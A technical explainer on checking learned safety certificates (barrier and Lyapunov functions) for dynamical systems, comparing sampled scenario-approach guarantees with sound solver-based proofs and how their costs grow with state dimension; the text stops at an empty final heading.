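# Sampled guarantees and sound proof for learned safety certificates: what each costs as state dimension grows, and when each counts as evidence

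## Certificates and the two ways of checking them

A safety certificate is a function that assigns a number to every state of a system. If the function satisfies a few inequalities at every state, the system provably either avoids a set of bad states or settles where its designers want it. For decades, control engineers have found such functions on paper or by numerical optimisation and used them to prove that a system settles. Since about 2019, researchers have trained neural networks to serve as certificates, often alongside a second network that controls the system, and the inequalities have become much harder to check. One way to check them is to test randomly drawn states and bound the probability of a failure elsewhere. The other is to prove that they hold over the whole domain.

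### Systems and their states

A dynamical system is a rule for how a state changes over time. The state, x, is the list of numbers that determine what happens next, and the state dimension, n, is the length of that list. A pendulum's state is its angle and how fast the angle is changing, so n = 2. The angle alone is not enough, since a pendulum pointing straight down may be at rest or in mid-swing. In continuous time the rule is a differential equation, ẋ = f(x), where f gives the direction and speed of change at each state. In discrete time the rule gives the next state, x(k+1) = f(x(k)). A trajectory is the path the state follows from a given starting point.

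Most systems of interest also take an input u, such as a motor torque. A controller is a function u(x) that computes this input from the current state. Together, the plant and controller form a system ẋ = f(x, u(x)), called the closed loop. The controller can be any kind of function, from a linear formula to a large network, and Rickard, Abate and Margellos (2025), in *Data-Driven Neural Certificate Synthesis*, accordingly treat a system with a controller "in the loop" as another instance of f. A network without memory does not increase the state dimension n, however many weights it has, but it can make f very complicated. A certificate applies to the closed loop, so retraining the controller voids it.

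### Inequalities in place of trajectories

Let X be the domain, X₀ the set of states where the system may start, and X_u the set of unsafe states. Simulation cannot show that no trajectory leads from X₀ to X_u, because X₀ usually contains infinitely many states and each run covers one of them for a finite time. Solving the equation is usually not possible either. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, a nonlinear system in general has no simple formula for the trajectory from a given starting state.

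A barrier certificate avoids the trajectories altogether. In the form that Prajna and Rantzer (2005), in *On the Necessity of Barrier Certificates*, give, it is a continuously differentiable function B with

- B(x) ≤ 0 at every x in X₀,
- B(x) > 0 at every x in X_u,
- Ḃ(x) = ∇B(x)·f(x) ≤ 0 at every x in X.

Here ∇B(x) is the vector of slopes of B, and its product with f(x) is the rate at which B changes as the system passes through x. If a trajectory ran from X₀ to X_u without leaving X, B would begin at or below zero and end above it. B would then have to rise somewhere on the way, but the derivative condition rules that out everywhere. Anyone who knows f can compute ∇B(x)·f(x) from x alone, which saves computing trajectories.

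Prajna and Rantzer give a toy example with four states and arrows 1→2, 2→3 and 2→4, where state 1 is the start and state 4 is unsafe. A certificate is four numbers, one per state, that never increase along an arrow, with the number at 4 above the number at 1. None exists here, since 4 is reachable from 1. If the last arrow is reversed, the numbers 0, 0, 0, 1 form a certificate. The check along arrows covers only three arrows, and this would still be true if they formed a loop and the number of paths were infinite.

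Requiring Ḃ ≤ 0 only where B = 0 does not guarantee safety. Prajna and Jadbabaie's 2004 paper *Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems Using Barrier Certificates*, which introduced the method, used this derivative condition in its main theorem, on the reasoning that a trajectory has to cross the zero level to become unsafe. For a counterexample, let ẋ = 1 and B(x) = x³, with starting states between −2 and −1 and unsafe states between 1 and 2. B vanishes only at x = 0, where its derivative along the flow is 3x² = 0, so every condition holds, yet every trajectory enters the unsafe set. Maghenem and Sanfelice's *On the Converse Safety Problem for Differential Inclusions* shows that checking the boundary suffices if ∇B is nonzero there and f is locally Lipschitz, meaning that nearby states have proportionately similar rates of change. The 2004 paper also gives a version that requires Ḃ ≤ 0 on all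 of X, which needs neither extra condition.

The corresponding certificate for stability is a Lyapunov function. If the equilibrium, the state where the system should come to rest, is at x = 0, a Lyapunov function V has V(0) = 0 and, at every other state of the domain, V(x) > 0 and V̇(x) = ∇V(x)·f(x) < 0. V generalizes the idea of energy. *Underactuated Robotics* (Tedrake, 2024) shows that a damped pendulum loses energy at a rate proportional to the square of its angular speed, and so ends up at rest, although nobody can write down its motion in closed form. (Energy is only nearly a Lyapunov function, because the loss is zero at the instant when the pendulum turns round, so the argument needs one more step.) The inequalities guarantee that a trajectory starting in a bounded set {V ≤ c} that lies wholly inside the domain stays in that set and converges to 0. Such a set is an inner estimate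 of the region of attraction, the set of all states from which the system returns to equilibrium. Starting elsewhere in the domain does not guarantee convergence, because a trajectory can leave the domain while V is falling.

A valid certificate of either kind proves the property it certifies, but failure to find one does not show that the system lacks that property. Prajna and Rantzer prove that safe systems have barrier certificates under some technical conditions. Without such conditions this can fail. Maghenem and Sanfelice give an example of a smooth, safe system in the plane that has no continuous barrier that depends on the state alone.

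### A certificate checked by hand

Tedrake's smallest example is the one-variable system ẋ = −x + x³. It has equilibria at −1, 0 and 1. Near zero the −x term dominates and pulls the state back, and beyond ±1 the cubic term wins and pushes it away. Try the quadratic V(x) = ½x². Then

V̇(x) = x(−x + x³) = −x² + x⁴ = −x²(1 − x²),

which is negative whenever 0 < |x| < 1. So V is a Lyapunov function on (−1, 1), and every state in that interval returns to 0. Two lines of algebra have covered a continuum of starting points.

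The same system has an equally simple barrier certificate, B(x) = x² − 0.5. Let X be the interval from −1 to 1, let the system start with |x| ≤ 0.5, and call it unsafe once |x| ≥ 0.9. Then B is at most −0.25 on the starting set and at least 0.31 on the unsafe set, and Ḃ(x) = −2x²(1 − x²) is never positive on X.

If we widen the domain for V slightly, to |x| ≤ 1.01, the inequality V̇ < 0 fails for 1 ≤ |x| ≤ 1.01. The states where a certificate's inequalities fail are its violating set, which here is just under 1% of the domain. If we test the inequality at 100 states drawn uniformly at random, there is about a 37% chance that all of them pass, even though a system that starts at 1.005 moves away and never returns.

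### Why a neural certificate resists the same treatment

The algebra worked because V̇ factored. *Neural Lyapunov Control* (Chang, Roohi and Gao, 2020) illustrates the neural case with a single unit, V(x) = tanh(a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + b), and the system ẋ₁ = −x₂², ẋ₂ = sin x₁. The derivative can still be analyzed by hand, since it is a positive factor times (−a₁x₂² + a₂ sin x₁), but a single tanh of a linear expression is no use as a Lyapunov function. With two layers, the derivative becomes a sum of many products of tanh terms and terms from the dynamics and the controller, with no common factor.

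Training does not fill the gap. Chang and colleagues minimise what they call the empirical Lyapunov risk over N sampled states x₁, …, x_N:

(1/N) Σ [max(0, −V(xᵢ)) + max(0, V̇(xᵢ))] + V(0)².

Each term is zero at a sample that violates neither condition and grows with the size of the violation, so a true Lyapunov function has zero risk. A function with zero risk may still not be a Lyapunov function, because it may violate the conditions between samples. The function that is zero everywhere also has zero risk, however many samples are used, because the loss does not penalise V = 0 or V̇ = 0, while the theorem excludes both away from the equilibrium.

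Such loopholes do arise in training. Peruffo, Ahmed and Abate (2020), in *Automated and Formal Synthesis of Neural Barrier Certificates for Dynamical Models*, wanted to penalise a positive derivative on the set where B = 0. A random sample almost never lands exactly on that set, so they widened it to a belt of states where B is close to zero. At every belt width they tried, training produced candidates with no samples in the belt, so the derivative penalty vanished without the derivative becoming negative. They changed the loss to reward samples that lie in the belt and have a negative derivative.

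The domain can also be wrong. SciML's *Estimating the Region of Attraction*, a software tutorial, trains a neural Lyapunov function for the same ẋ = −x + x³ on the interval from −2 to 2. No function can pass on all of that interval, because f(1) = 0 and so V̇(1) = 0 whatever V is. Training has to find the part of the domain where a certificate exists, and someone then has to check that it found the right part.

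### Sampling or proof

The statistical method draws N states independently from a chosen probability distribution and fits the certificate by imposing the inequalities at those states only. A theorem then gives a violation level ε and a confidence parameter β such that, with probability at least 1 − β over the draw, a new state from the same distribution violates the inequalities with probability at most ε. This is the scenario approach, and the earliest source cited for it in *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (Samari, Abate and colleagues, 2026) is Calafiore and Campi's 2006 work. In its basic form, the required N depends on ε, β and the number d of adjustable parameters in the certificate, but not on the state dimension n. The method also works without equations for f if the system can be run and its behavior recorded. Rickard and colleagues sample whole trajectories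 in this way, so their bound applies to the next trajectory rather than the next state. The guarantee is probabilistic even when the system is deterministic, because the samples are drawn at random, and Samari and colleagues count this as a limitation.

The other way to check a certificate is sound verification, which never accepts a certificate that fails anywhere in the stated domain of the stated model. It usually works by negating the certificate's inequalities and searching for a state that satisfies the negation. For a Lyapunov function, this is a state x away from the equilibrium with V(x) ≤ 0 or V̇(x) ≥ 0. An SMT solver, a program that decides whether a logical formula with arithmetic in it has a solution, does the search. If it proves that no such state exists, the certificate holds at every state in the domain. If it returns a state, that state joins the training set and the network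 trains again. Some solvers, such as dReal, may return a state that only nearly violates the inequalities, but such a false alarm leads only to unnecessary training, never to a wrong acceptance.

A sound proof applies only to its stated domain. Chang and colleagues exclude a tiny ball around the equilibrium from the search to avoid numerical trouble, so their proof does not cover the inside of the ball. Peruffo and colleagues verify the derivative condition only where B = 0, which strictly requires Maghenem and Sanfelice's extra assumptions. In their largest benchmark, as they describe it, the domain is a ball of radius 4 in eight dimensions, while the unsafe set surrounds the point (−2, …, −2), about 5.7 from the origin. No trajectory could reach that set without first leaving the domain, so the proof is sound but provides almost no evidence of safety.

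Computing a certificate did not always prove it valid, even before anyone used neural networks. Prajna and Jadbabaie searched for polynomial barriers by sum-of-squares programming, which writes a polynomial as a sum of squares to show that it is never negative. For fixed polynomial degrees, the amount of computation grows only polynomially with n, but the arithmetic is approximate. When Peruffo and colleagues ran a standard sum-of-squares tool on their eight benchmarks, it produced candidates for five. An exact solver confirmed one, refuted another and ran out of time on the other three.

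In early work on neural certificates, Richards and colleagues validated relaxed Lyapunov conditions by sampling. Chang and colleagues put a solver in the training loop, and *Formal Synthesis of Lyapunov Neural Networks* (2020) used one to decide whether a network is a Lyapunov function. More recent training methods often leave the solver out of the loop. *Neural-NPV Control* (2026) says solvers need a lot of computation and instead searches for states that violate the certificate conditions by projected gradient descent, which starts from a state and repeatedly steps towards larger violations. *PolarNet* (2026), reviewing the field, describes this kind of search as approximate. It is good at finding violations, but finding none proves nothing, and without random sampling there is no ε to report either.

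Peruffo and colleagues timed training and solver calls on systems with four, six and eight state variables, averaging over 100 runs. One round of training took 36, 37 and 42 seconds, while one call to the solver took 0.66, 0.67 and 32 seconds, even though the barriers were linear functions of the state. The jump in solver time at eight variables may help explain why people avoid the solver. Three systems are too few to establish a growth rate, but the problem is NP-hard, and the computation needed for a proof can grow exponentially with n in the worst case.

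The effort needed for a sampled guarantee need not grow with the state dimension, while the effort needed for a proof can grow steeply, but the two establish different statements. On |x| ≤ 1.01, the function ½x² meets a violation level of 1% under uniform sampling, yet a sound verifier would reject it. Both results are correct because the sampled guarantee allows a small fraction of violations and the proof allows none. The remaining questions are how much the sampled guarantee actually depends on the state dimension, and in which uses a violation level above zero is good enough.

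## Why the number of samples does not depend on the state dimension

The sampled guarantee rests on a short probability argument, which is simplest when the certificate is finished before sampling begins. Fitting the certificate to the samples complicates the argument and requires extra data, with the amount depending on how much freedom the fitting procedure has.

### A finished certificate and fresh samples

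Take a finished certificate, and let p be the probability that a state drawn from the chosen distribution lands in its violating set. Nobody knows p, but it is one fixed number. Each sampled state either passes the inequalities or fails them, so N independent samples all pass with probability (1−p)^N. If p is greater than ε, that probability is less than (1−ε)^N. Choose N so that

(1−ε)^N ≤ β,

and a certificate with a violation probability above ε has a chance of at most β of passing every check. Taking logarithms gives N ≥ ln(1/β)/(−ln(1−ε)). Since −ln(1−ε) is slightly more than ε, N ≥ ln(1/β)/ε is always enough. For ε = 0.001 and β = 10⁻⁶ the exact count is 13,809.

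Neither n nor d appears in the formula, because each sample gives a single pass or fail whatever the state dimension. A larger n makes each check slower, since ∇V(x)·f(x) takes more arithmetic, but the number of checks stays the same. For ½x² on |x| ≤ 1.01, the chance of passing is 37% with 100 uniform samples and about 1 in 21,000 with 1,000. These chances would be the same for a certificate in fifty dimensions whose violating set had the same probability.

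N grows only logarithmically as β shrinks, so lowering β from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹⁶ raises N only from 13,809 to 36,823. Reducing ε has a much larger effect, because dividing it by ten multiplies N by ten.

### When the samples also shape the certificate

The argument holds only if p is fixed before the draw. If the samples also determine the certificate, p depends on them and the calculation is no longer valid. In the extreme case, a very flexible function could satisfy the inequalities at all N sampled states and violate them everywhere else, which gives p = 1.

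One crude fix works for any training method. Suppose training can only return one of M certificates, all listed in advance. A certificate with a violation probability above ε passes all N samples with probability less than (1−ε)^N, so the chance that any such certificate passes is at most M(1−ε)^N. This chance is at most β when N ≥ (ln M + ln(1/β))/ε. A network with w weights of 32 bits each is one of at most 2^(32w) networks, so ln M is about 22w. For a network with 4,928 weights, ε = 0.001 and β = 10⁻⁶, this gives about 109 million samples.

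This count is larger than necessary because it allows for every function that the network could represent. A much smaller count is enough when the certificate depends on only a few of the N samples, because the rest are then almost as good as fresh ones.

### A certificate fitted by a convex program

For convex problems, the number of decision variables limits how many samples matter. *PAC One-Step Safety Certification for Black-Box Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems* (Wu, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard form of a scenario program. The program minimises a linear cost over a vector z of d decision variables, subject to g(z, xᵢ) ≤ 0 at N sampled points x₁, …, x_N. The vector z ranges over a closed convex set, g is continuous and convex in z for every fixed x, and a tie-break rule makes the solution unique.

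The convexity requirement concerns z alone, and g may depend on x in any way. This is why the method suits nonlinear systems. Write the certificate as a weighted sum of fixed functions, called features:

V(x) = θ₁φ₁(x) + … + θ_dφ_d(x).

The features φⱼ might be monomials such as x₁² and x₁x₂, and the weights θ are the decision variables. Differentiation is linear, so V̇(x) = θ₁∇φ₁(x)·f(x) + … + θ_d∇φ_d(x)·f(x). At a sampled state xᵢ, φⱼ(xᵢ) and ∇φⱼ(xᵢ)·f(xᵢ) are numbers, so each certificate condition becomes a linear inequality in θ, however complicated f is.

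Campi and Garatti (2007), in *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Robust Convex Programs*, found how often the fitted solution can fail on a new sample. (The *SIAM Journal on Optimization* published the paper in 2008.) If the sampled program has a solution, then with probability at least 1−β that solution has a violation probability of at most ε, provided that

C(N,0)(1−ε)^N + C(N,1) ε(1−ε)^(N−1) + … + C(N,d−1) ε^(d−1)(1−ε)^(N−d+1) ≤ β.

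C(N,i) is the number of ways to choose i items out of N. The left-hand side is the probability of getting fewer than d heads in N tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability ε. For d = 1 only the term (1−ε)^N remains, so fitting one variable requires no more samples than checking a finished certificate.

The case d = 1 also shows where the bound comes from. With V(x) = ½x² as before, let γ be the smallest number such that V̇(xᵢ) ≤ γ at all N sampled states, which is a limit on how fast V can rise. Then γ is the largest sampled value of V̇, and discarding any sample other than the one that attains it leaves γ unchanged. A new state violates the limit only if its V̇ is larger than every sampled value. Each of the N+1 independent draws is equally likely to have the largest V̇, so the average probability of a violation is 1/(N+1).

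A support sample is one whose removal changes the optimum, and a program with d variables has at most d of them. In a linear program with two variables, for example, the optimum normally sits at a corner where two constraint lines meet, and removing any other line does not move it. Suppose we draw N+1 samples and fit the program to all but one. The omitted sample can violate the fitted solution only if it is a support sample of the full set, because adding back a sample that satisfies the solution does not change the optimum. By symmetry, each of the N+1 samples is equally likely to be the omitted one, so the average violation probability is at most d/(N+1). A 2009 note, *On the expected probability of constraint violation in sampled convex programs*, uses a similar counting technique to derive the exact expected violation probability.

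The quickest way to turn the average into a statement with confidence 1−β is Markov's inequality, which bounds the chance that the violation probability exceeds ε by d/(ε(N+1)). With d = 65, ε = 0.001 and β = 10⁻⁶, that would take 65 billion samples. *Uncertain Convex Programs* (Calafiore and Campi, 2005) proved an explicit bound on the share of constraints that a sampled solution may violate. Campi and Garatti later improved on earlier bounds by finding the whole distribution of the violation probability.

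Their proof starts with fully-supported problems, where exactly d samples hold the optimum in place (with probability one). Pick any d of the N samples, fit the program to those alone, and call the resulting violation probability v. These d samples determine the overall optimum exactly when the other N−d samples all satisfy their solution, which happens with probability (1−v)^(N−d). There are C(N,d) ways to pick d samples, and only one pick determines the optimum, so

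C(N,d) × average of (1−v)^(N−d) = 1 for every N ≥ d.

The only distribution of v that satisfies all these equations is P(v ≤ t) = t^d. The probability that the optimum from N samples has a violation probability above ε is then the integral of C(N,d)(1−v)^(N−d)·d·v^(d−1) from ε to 1. Integrating by parts d−1 times turns this into the binomial sum above. For fully-supported problems the result is an equality, so no tighter bound holds without further assumptions. Campi and Garatti show that the same sum is an upper bound for all other convex programs.

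The sum is awkward to solve for N, so most papers use a simpler condition that is sufficient:

N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + d).

The condition N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + d) follows from a Chernoff bound, which limits the probability that a sum of coin tosses falls far below its mean. In N tosses that each land heads with probability ε, the expected number of heads is Nε, and the probability of fewer than d heads is at most exp(−(Nε−d)²/(2Nε)) when Nε is larger than d. Substituting Nε = 2(ln(1/β)+d) makes this bound at most β. For d = 65, ε = 0.001 and β = 10⁻⁶, the condition requires 157,632 samples. Solving the binomial sum directly gives about 111,000, which is roughly eight times as many as a finished certificate needs.

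The state dimension n does not appear in the proof, which counts samples and makes no assumption about what a sample is. The samples can be points in the plane, states with ten entries or whole trajectories. However, a good certificate usually needs more features as n grows, and the theorem does not limit how many.

### Refitting only the last layer of a network

The theorem does not cover ordinary training, because a neural network's output is not a convex function of all its weights. But if the last layer has no activation function, the output is linear in that layer's weights. Kong, Escobar and colleagues (2026), in *Training with Hard Constraints*, use this for systems disturbed by random noise. They first train the whole network by any convenient method. Then they freeze every layer but the last and refit the last layer's weights as a scenario program, using the outputs of the last hidden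 layer as features.

The certificate V must be non-negative everywhere, at most 1 on the starting set and at least some number b on the unsafe set. Outside the goal and the unsafe set, its expected rate of change must be negative. If these conditions hold, the system reaches the goal before the unsafe set with probability at least 1−1/b, because V starts at 1 or less and falls on average, so it is unlikely to reach b. The expected rate of change contains first and second derivatives of V, both of which are linear in the last-layer weights. Maximising b subject to the conditions at N sampled states is therefore a linear program.

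Kong and colleagues' network for a ten-variable system has two hidden layers of 64 units, and of its 4,928 weights, only the 64 in the last layer are decision variables. Adding b gives d = 65. (The sample count in their theorem includes the last-layer weights and bias but leaves out b, a difference of one.) The networks they use for three of their systems have 16 units in the second hidden layer, so d = 17 and the simple count gives 61,632 samples for the same ε and β. These smaller networks also give the linear program fewer features to combine.

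The program may have no solution. The sampled conditions are a subset of the conditions over the whole domain, so infeasibility proves that no choice of last-layer weights gives a valid certificate with these features. More samples cannot help, and the remedy is better features or a smaller domain. When Kong and colleagues kept the pre-trained weights and solved only for b, the program was infeasible in every case study, because at least one sampled state violated a condition. Refitting the last layer made it feasible. Wu and colleagues avoid infeasibility by adding a variable ξ ≥ 0 that relaxes the condition on how the barrier changes from one step to the next. Their program always has a solution, but the solution counts as a barrier certificate only if the optimal ξ is zero.

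The theorem also requires the features to be independent of the samples in the linear program. If the same states helped to train the frozen layers, those layers may already fit them, and d = 65 no longer counts everything that the samples influenced. Drawing new states after freezing the layers solves this, and it is usually easy in a simulator. When each sample is an experiment on a real machine, it means splitting a limited data set between training the features and obtaining the guarantee.

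### A network trained by gradient descent

Sometimes the last layer is not enough, and gradient descent has to adjust the whole network. Statistical learning theory provides sample counts for non-convex templates too. The one that Wu and colleagues use depends on the VC dimension v, the largest number of samples that a family of pass/fail rules can split in every possible way:

N ≥ (5/ε)(ln(4/β) + v·ln(40/ε)).

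With v = 65, ε = 0.001 and β = 10⁻⁶, this comes to about 3.5 million samples, over twenty times the number in the convex case. For a whole network, v generally grows with the number of weights.

A compression set gives a bound that depends on the training run instead. It is a subset of the samples from which the algorithm would return the same certificate as from all N. The full sample set always qualifies, but it leaves no samples to test the result. When a compression set has only k samples, with k much smaller than N, the other N−k can test the certificate because they did not influence it.

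The counting argument for finite lists gives a bound on the violation probability. There are C(N,k) subsets of size k, and each determines one certificate. If a certificate has a violation probability above ε, it passes the other N−k samples with probability less than (1−ε)^(N−k). Since k is unknown in advance, we allow a failure probability of β/N for each possible value of k. Solving C(N,k)(1−ε)^(N−k) = β/N for ε gives the bound, which is valid if the certificate passes all N−k remaining samples.

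Work that began with Littlestone and Warmuth has tightened such bounds for well-behaved algorithms, according to *Preferent Compression Bounds Are Tight* (2026). The version now common in the certificate literature is from Campi and Garatti's *Compression, Generalization and Learning* (2023). It bounds the probability that one more sample would change the compression set. This also bounds the violation probability of the certificate, as Rickard and colleagues show: if a new trajectory violates the certificate, training with that trajectory included must return a different certificate, and so the compression set must change. The bound, ε(k, β, N), is the solution between k/N and 1 of

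(β/2N) Σ C(m,k)/C(N,k) · (1−ε)^(m−N) + (β/6N) Σ C(m,k)/C(N,k) · (1−ε)^(m−N) = 1,

where m runs from k to N−1 in the left sum and from N+1 to 4N in the right one. When Nε is well above k, the equation nearly reduces to a simpler one, in which the probability of exactly k heads in N tosses equals β/(2Nε). It contains k, β and N, but neither n nor the number of weights.

The table compares the two compression bounds for N = 1,000 and β = 10⁻⁵. For a finished certificate with no violations, the same N and β give ε = 0.0114.

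| Compression set size k | ε from counting subsets | ε(k, β, N) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0183 | 0.0148 |
| 1 | 0.0250 | 0.0178 |
| 2 | 0.0311 | 0.0204 |
| 20 | 0.110 | 0.053 |
| 100 | 0.315 | 0.158 |

Even with k = 0, the compression bounds are above 0.0114, because they must hold for every k that could have occurred. For large k, the ratio k/N makes up most of the bound. *Learning by Compression* (2026) describes k/N as an estimator of the probability that the compression changes, to which one must add a margin.

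The sharper bound requires the algorithm to have a property called preference, which means that a subset that is not a compression set for some collection of samples cannot become one when another sample is added. Rickard and colleagues also assume that no single trajectory has positive probability, and that if a subset remains a compression set after adding each of several new samples separately, it remains one after adding them all together.

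Finding a small compression set is the hard part, because retraining on every subset is impractical and a sample whose constraint is inactive at the end of training may still have influenced the path that gradient descent took. Rickard and colleagues therefore build the set during training. Their loss for a trajectory is positive if the certificate fails to change as required along it, and they minimise the worst loss over the N trajectories.

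The algorithm starts from fixed initial weights and an empty set K. It first trains on the conditions that do not involve the dynamics, such as V ≤ 0 on the starting set, until their loss is zero. Each later iteration computes the loss gradient for the trajectory in K with the largest loss, and for every trajectory whose loss is at least as large. If one of these other gradients is non-zero and makes an angle of 90 degrees or more with the gradient from K, a step that reduces the largest loss in K would not reduce that trajectory's loss. The algorithm then steps along the conflicting gradient and adds its trajectory to K. Otherwise it steps along the gradient from K and leaves K unchanged. Training stops when the worst loss no longer improves by more than a set tolerance.

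Only trajectories in K have changed the weights in response to the dynamics. Rickard and colleagues prove that K is a compression set and that the algorithm has the required properties. The proof needs the initial weights to be independent of the samples, for the same reason that Kong and colleagues' features must be. The algorithm may stop short of a good minimum, and Rickard and colleagues do not claim that it reaches even a local one. If some trajectories still have positive loss, an outer loop discards all the trajectories in K, retrains on the rest, and repeats until the worst remaining loss is zero. Every discarded trajectory counts towards k, so the guarantee is weaker for difficult problems.

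An easy problem can end with a very small k. For an eight-variable system with N = 1,000 and β = 10⁻⁵, Rickard and colleagues report an average ε of 0.019, which corresponds in the table to one or two trajectories in the compression set. A set this small is plausible because the conditions on the starting and unsafe sets largely determine the certificate, and the algorithm trains on those conditions with separate points that do not count towards N. Because there are only finitely many of these points, the conditions could still fail between them, and the formula for ε does not cover such a failure.

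With a compression set, the engineer learns ε only after collecting N samples and training, whereas a convex program lets the engineer choose ε and β and compute N before collecting any data.

### Testing a finished network on samples set aside

A simpler option is to train the network on one data set and test it on another. The certificate is then finished before the second draw, and the argument for a finished certificate applies to a network of any size. It also extends to tests that some samples fail. If k of the N fresh samples violate the certificate, ε is valid when

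C(N,0)(1−ε)^N + C(N,1) ε(1−ε)^(N−1) + … + C(N,k) ε^k(1−ε)^(N−k) ≤ β.

The sum is the probability of at most k failures in N draws when each draw fails with probability ε. The bound has the same form as the one in the convex theorem with d = k+1, and when k = 0 it reduces to (1−ε)^N ≤ β.

Lin and Bansal (2023) derive this formula in two ways in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*. They study networks that predict the states from which a system can avoid danger. They draw N states from a candidate safe set, simulate each one under the learned controller, and count the k that end up unsafe. One derivation uses scenario optimisation. The other uses split conformal prediction, a machine learning method that scores every example in a held-out calibration set, takes a high quantile q of the scores as a threshold, and bounds how often a new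 example's score will exceed it.

The equivalence follows from a scenario program with one variable, which finds the smallest g such that every score is at most g. Its solution is the largest score. If we discard the k largest scores and solve again, the solution is the largest remaining score. This is the conformal quantile q when k = ⌊(N+1)α−1⌋, where α is the user's chosen error rate. A version of the scenario theorem that permits discarded samples bounds the probability that a new score exceeds g, using the binomial sum above. In conformal prediction, the probability that a new score is at most q follows a Beta distribution with parameters N−k and k+1. A standard identity equates the Beta cumulative distribution function with the same binomial sum, so both methods return the same ε for the same N, k and β.

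Conformal prediction is better known for a weaker guarantee, that a new score is at most q with probability at least 1−α. This probability is averaged over both the calibration draw and the new example, and for k discarded scores it is (N−k)/(N+1). This average corresponds to the d/(N+1) average in the convex proof. Samari and colleagues draw the same distinction and note that only conformal variants that hold the calibration set fixed come close to the scenario guarantee.

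The formula was derived for a fixed number of discarded samples, but it also holds when k is known only after the test. It has the same form as the classical exact confidence limit for an unknown proportion, which allows k to be random as long as the candidate is fixed. Choosing among several candidates by comparing their k on the same samples would need a correction.

In one of Lin and Bansal's tests, on a nine-variable problem with three vehicles, 731 of 3,684,118 sampled states were unsafe. With β = 0.1, this gives ε = 0.00021, barely above the observed rate of 0.00020. More samples would close this gap but would not push ε below the true violation probability, which only a better network or a smaller safe set can reduce.

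When each sample is a whole trajectory, the test does not need a certificate. Rickard and colleagues check directly whether 1,000 sampled trajectories are safe, find no violation, and obtain ε = 0.011 at β = 10⁻⁵ within seconds. Their certificates for the same systems have larger values of ε and can take hours to train, but the researchers hope to use them to design controllers. Someone who only wants to know how likely the next trajectory is to be unsafe would do better to count unsafe trajectories.

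All of these methods need a number of samples that grows as 1/ε. A finished certificate that passes at every sample needs about 13.8 million samples for ε = 10⁻⁶ and 13.8 billion for ε = 10⁻⁹, both at β = 10⁻⁶. In Lin and Bansal's scheme, each sample is a simulation.

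## Where the state dimension comes back

The sample counts for fitted and tested certificates depend on ε, β and d, but not on the state dimension n. However, sensible choices of d and ε for a particular system depend on n.

### Larger systems need more coefficients

A common template for a certificate is a polynomial whose coefficients are the decision variables. *Data-driven verification and synthesis of stochastic systems via barrier certificates* (Salamati, Lavaei and colleagues, 2021) uses it for systems with unknown dynamics and random disturbances. A polynomial of degree 4 in n variables has C(n+4, 4) coefficients, one for the constant and one for every product of up to four variables, with repeats allowed, such as x₂ or x₁³x₂. The table also gives the number of samples from the simple condition N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + d), for ε = 0.001 and β = 10⁻⁶.

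| State dimension n | Coefficients d | Samples N |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15 | 57,632 |
| 10 | 1,001 | 2,029,632 |
| 20 | 10,626 | 21,279,632 |

For a fixed degree, this growth is polynomial. At degree 4 it is roughly n⁴/24 for large n. The linear program becomes a problem before the sampling does. With 20 variables, its constraint matrix has 21 million rows and 10,626 columns. Almost all the entries are non-zero, so the matrix takes about 1.8 terabytes to store at 8 bytes per entry. With 10 variables, it takes 16 gigabytes. The number of coefficients also grows with the degree, from 231 for a quadratic in 20 variables to 230,230 for a polynomial of degree 6.

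The certificate does not have to be a full polynomial, however. Kong and colleagues refit 64 last-layer weights for their ten-variable system using 157,632 samples, about a thirteenth of what the degree-4 polynomial would need. The theorem would also allow 64 features for a twenty-variable system, but 64 features may not be enough to express a valid certificate for that system.

Testing a finished certificate on fresh samples gives a guarantee that does not depend on d. Any certificate that passes at 13,809 new states meets ε = 0.001 at β = 10⁻⁶, whether it has 15 coefficients or 10,626. However, a polynomial with 10,626 coefficients, fitted to a million states, can have an average violation probability of about 1%, and at that rate it has essentially no chance of passing all 13,809 checks. A larger test can tolerate some failures. If 0.05% of the fresh states fail, a test of about 80,000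 states is enough for ε = 0.001. The number of fresh states needed therefore does not depend on n or d, but the effort of finding a certificate good enough to pass does.

A third option is to demand more of the certificate at each sample. Lauer (2024), in *Margin-based scenario approach to robust optimization in high dimension*, replaces each sampled constraint g(z, xᵢ) ≤ 0 by g(z, xᵢ) ≤ −γ, where the margin γ is a positive number fixed in advance. For a certificate that is linear in its weights, g(z, x) is a product ψ(x)·z, where ψ(x) lists the numbers that multiply the weights at state x. Let τ be the greatest length of ψ(x) over the domain and Λ the greatest length allowed for z. With probability at least 1−β, every z that satisfies the tightened constraints then has a violation probability of at most

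ε = 2τΛ/(γ√N) + √(ln(1/β)/(2N)).

The number of weights does not appear in the bound because the proof depends on the lengths of vectors. The proof measures how closely some allowed z could match random +1 and −1 labels on the N samples. This depends on the length of the sum of the vectors ψ(xᵢ), each given a random sign, and that length averages at most τ√N, however many components the vectors have.

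Lauer tested the bound on a convex problem with 500 decision variables, 1,000 samples and β = 0.01. The standard bound was above 1, so it was useless, and the standard solution violated the constraints for 45% of fresh samples. With γ = 0.5, the margin bound was 0.174. The margin solution's measured violation rate rounded to zero, and its objective value was 2.6% worse than the standard solution's. The bound also holds for non-convex problems and for solutions that are not optimal, as long as the constraints have a suitable form, which polynomials do.

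The drawback of the margin bound is that the number of samples N grows as 1/ε². For τΛ/γ = 2 and β = 10⁻⁶, it requires about 440,000 samples at a violation level of ε = 0.01, while the standard condition with d = 10,626 requires 2.1 million. At ε = 0.001, the margin bound requires 44 million and the standard condition requires 21 million.

The state dimension can also raise N through τ. In the condition for the starting set, ψ(x) is the list of features. At a corner of the cube from −1 to 1, every monomial equals 1 or −1, so the length of ψ(x) is √d, or about 103 for a degree-4 polynomial in 20 variables. With Λ and γ fixed, N then grows in proportion to d again. Rescaling the domain to fit inside a ball of radius 1 keeps τ below √5 for every n, but it makes most monomials tiny, so the weights must be larger to reach the same margin. A derivative condition can have no margin at an equilibrium,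 where V̇ = 0, so a designer has to cut out a neighbourhood of the equilibrium or use a kind of certificate whose value may rise slightly.

### What a small probability can hide

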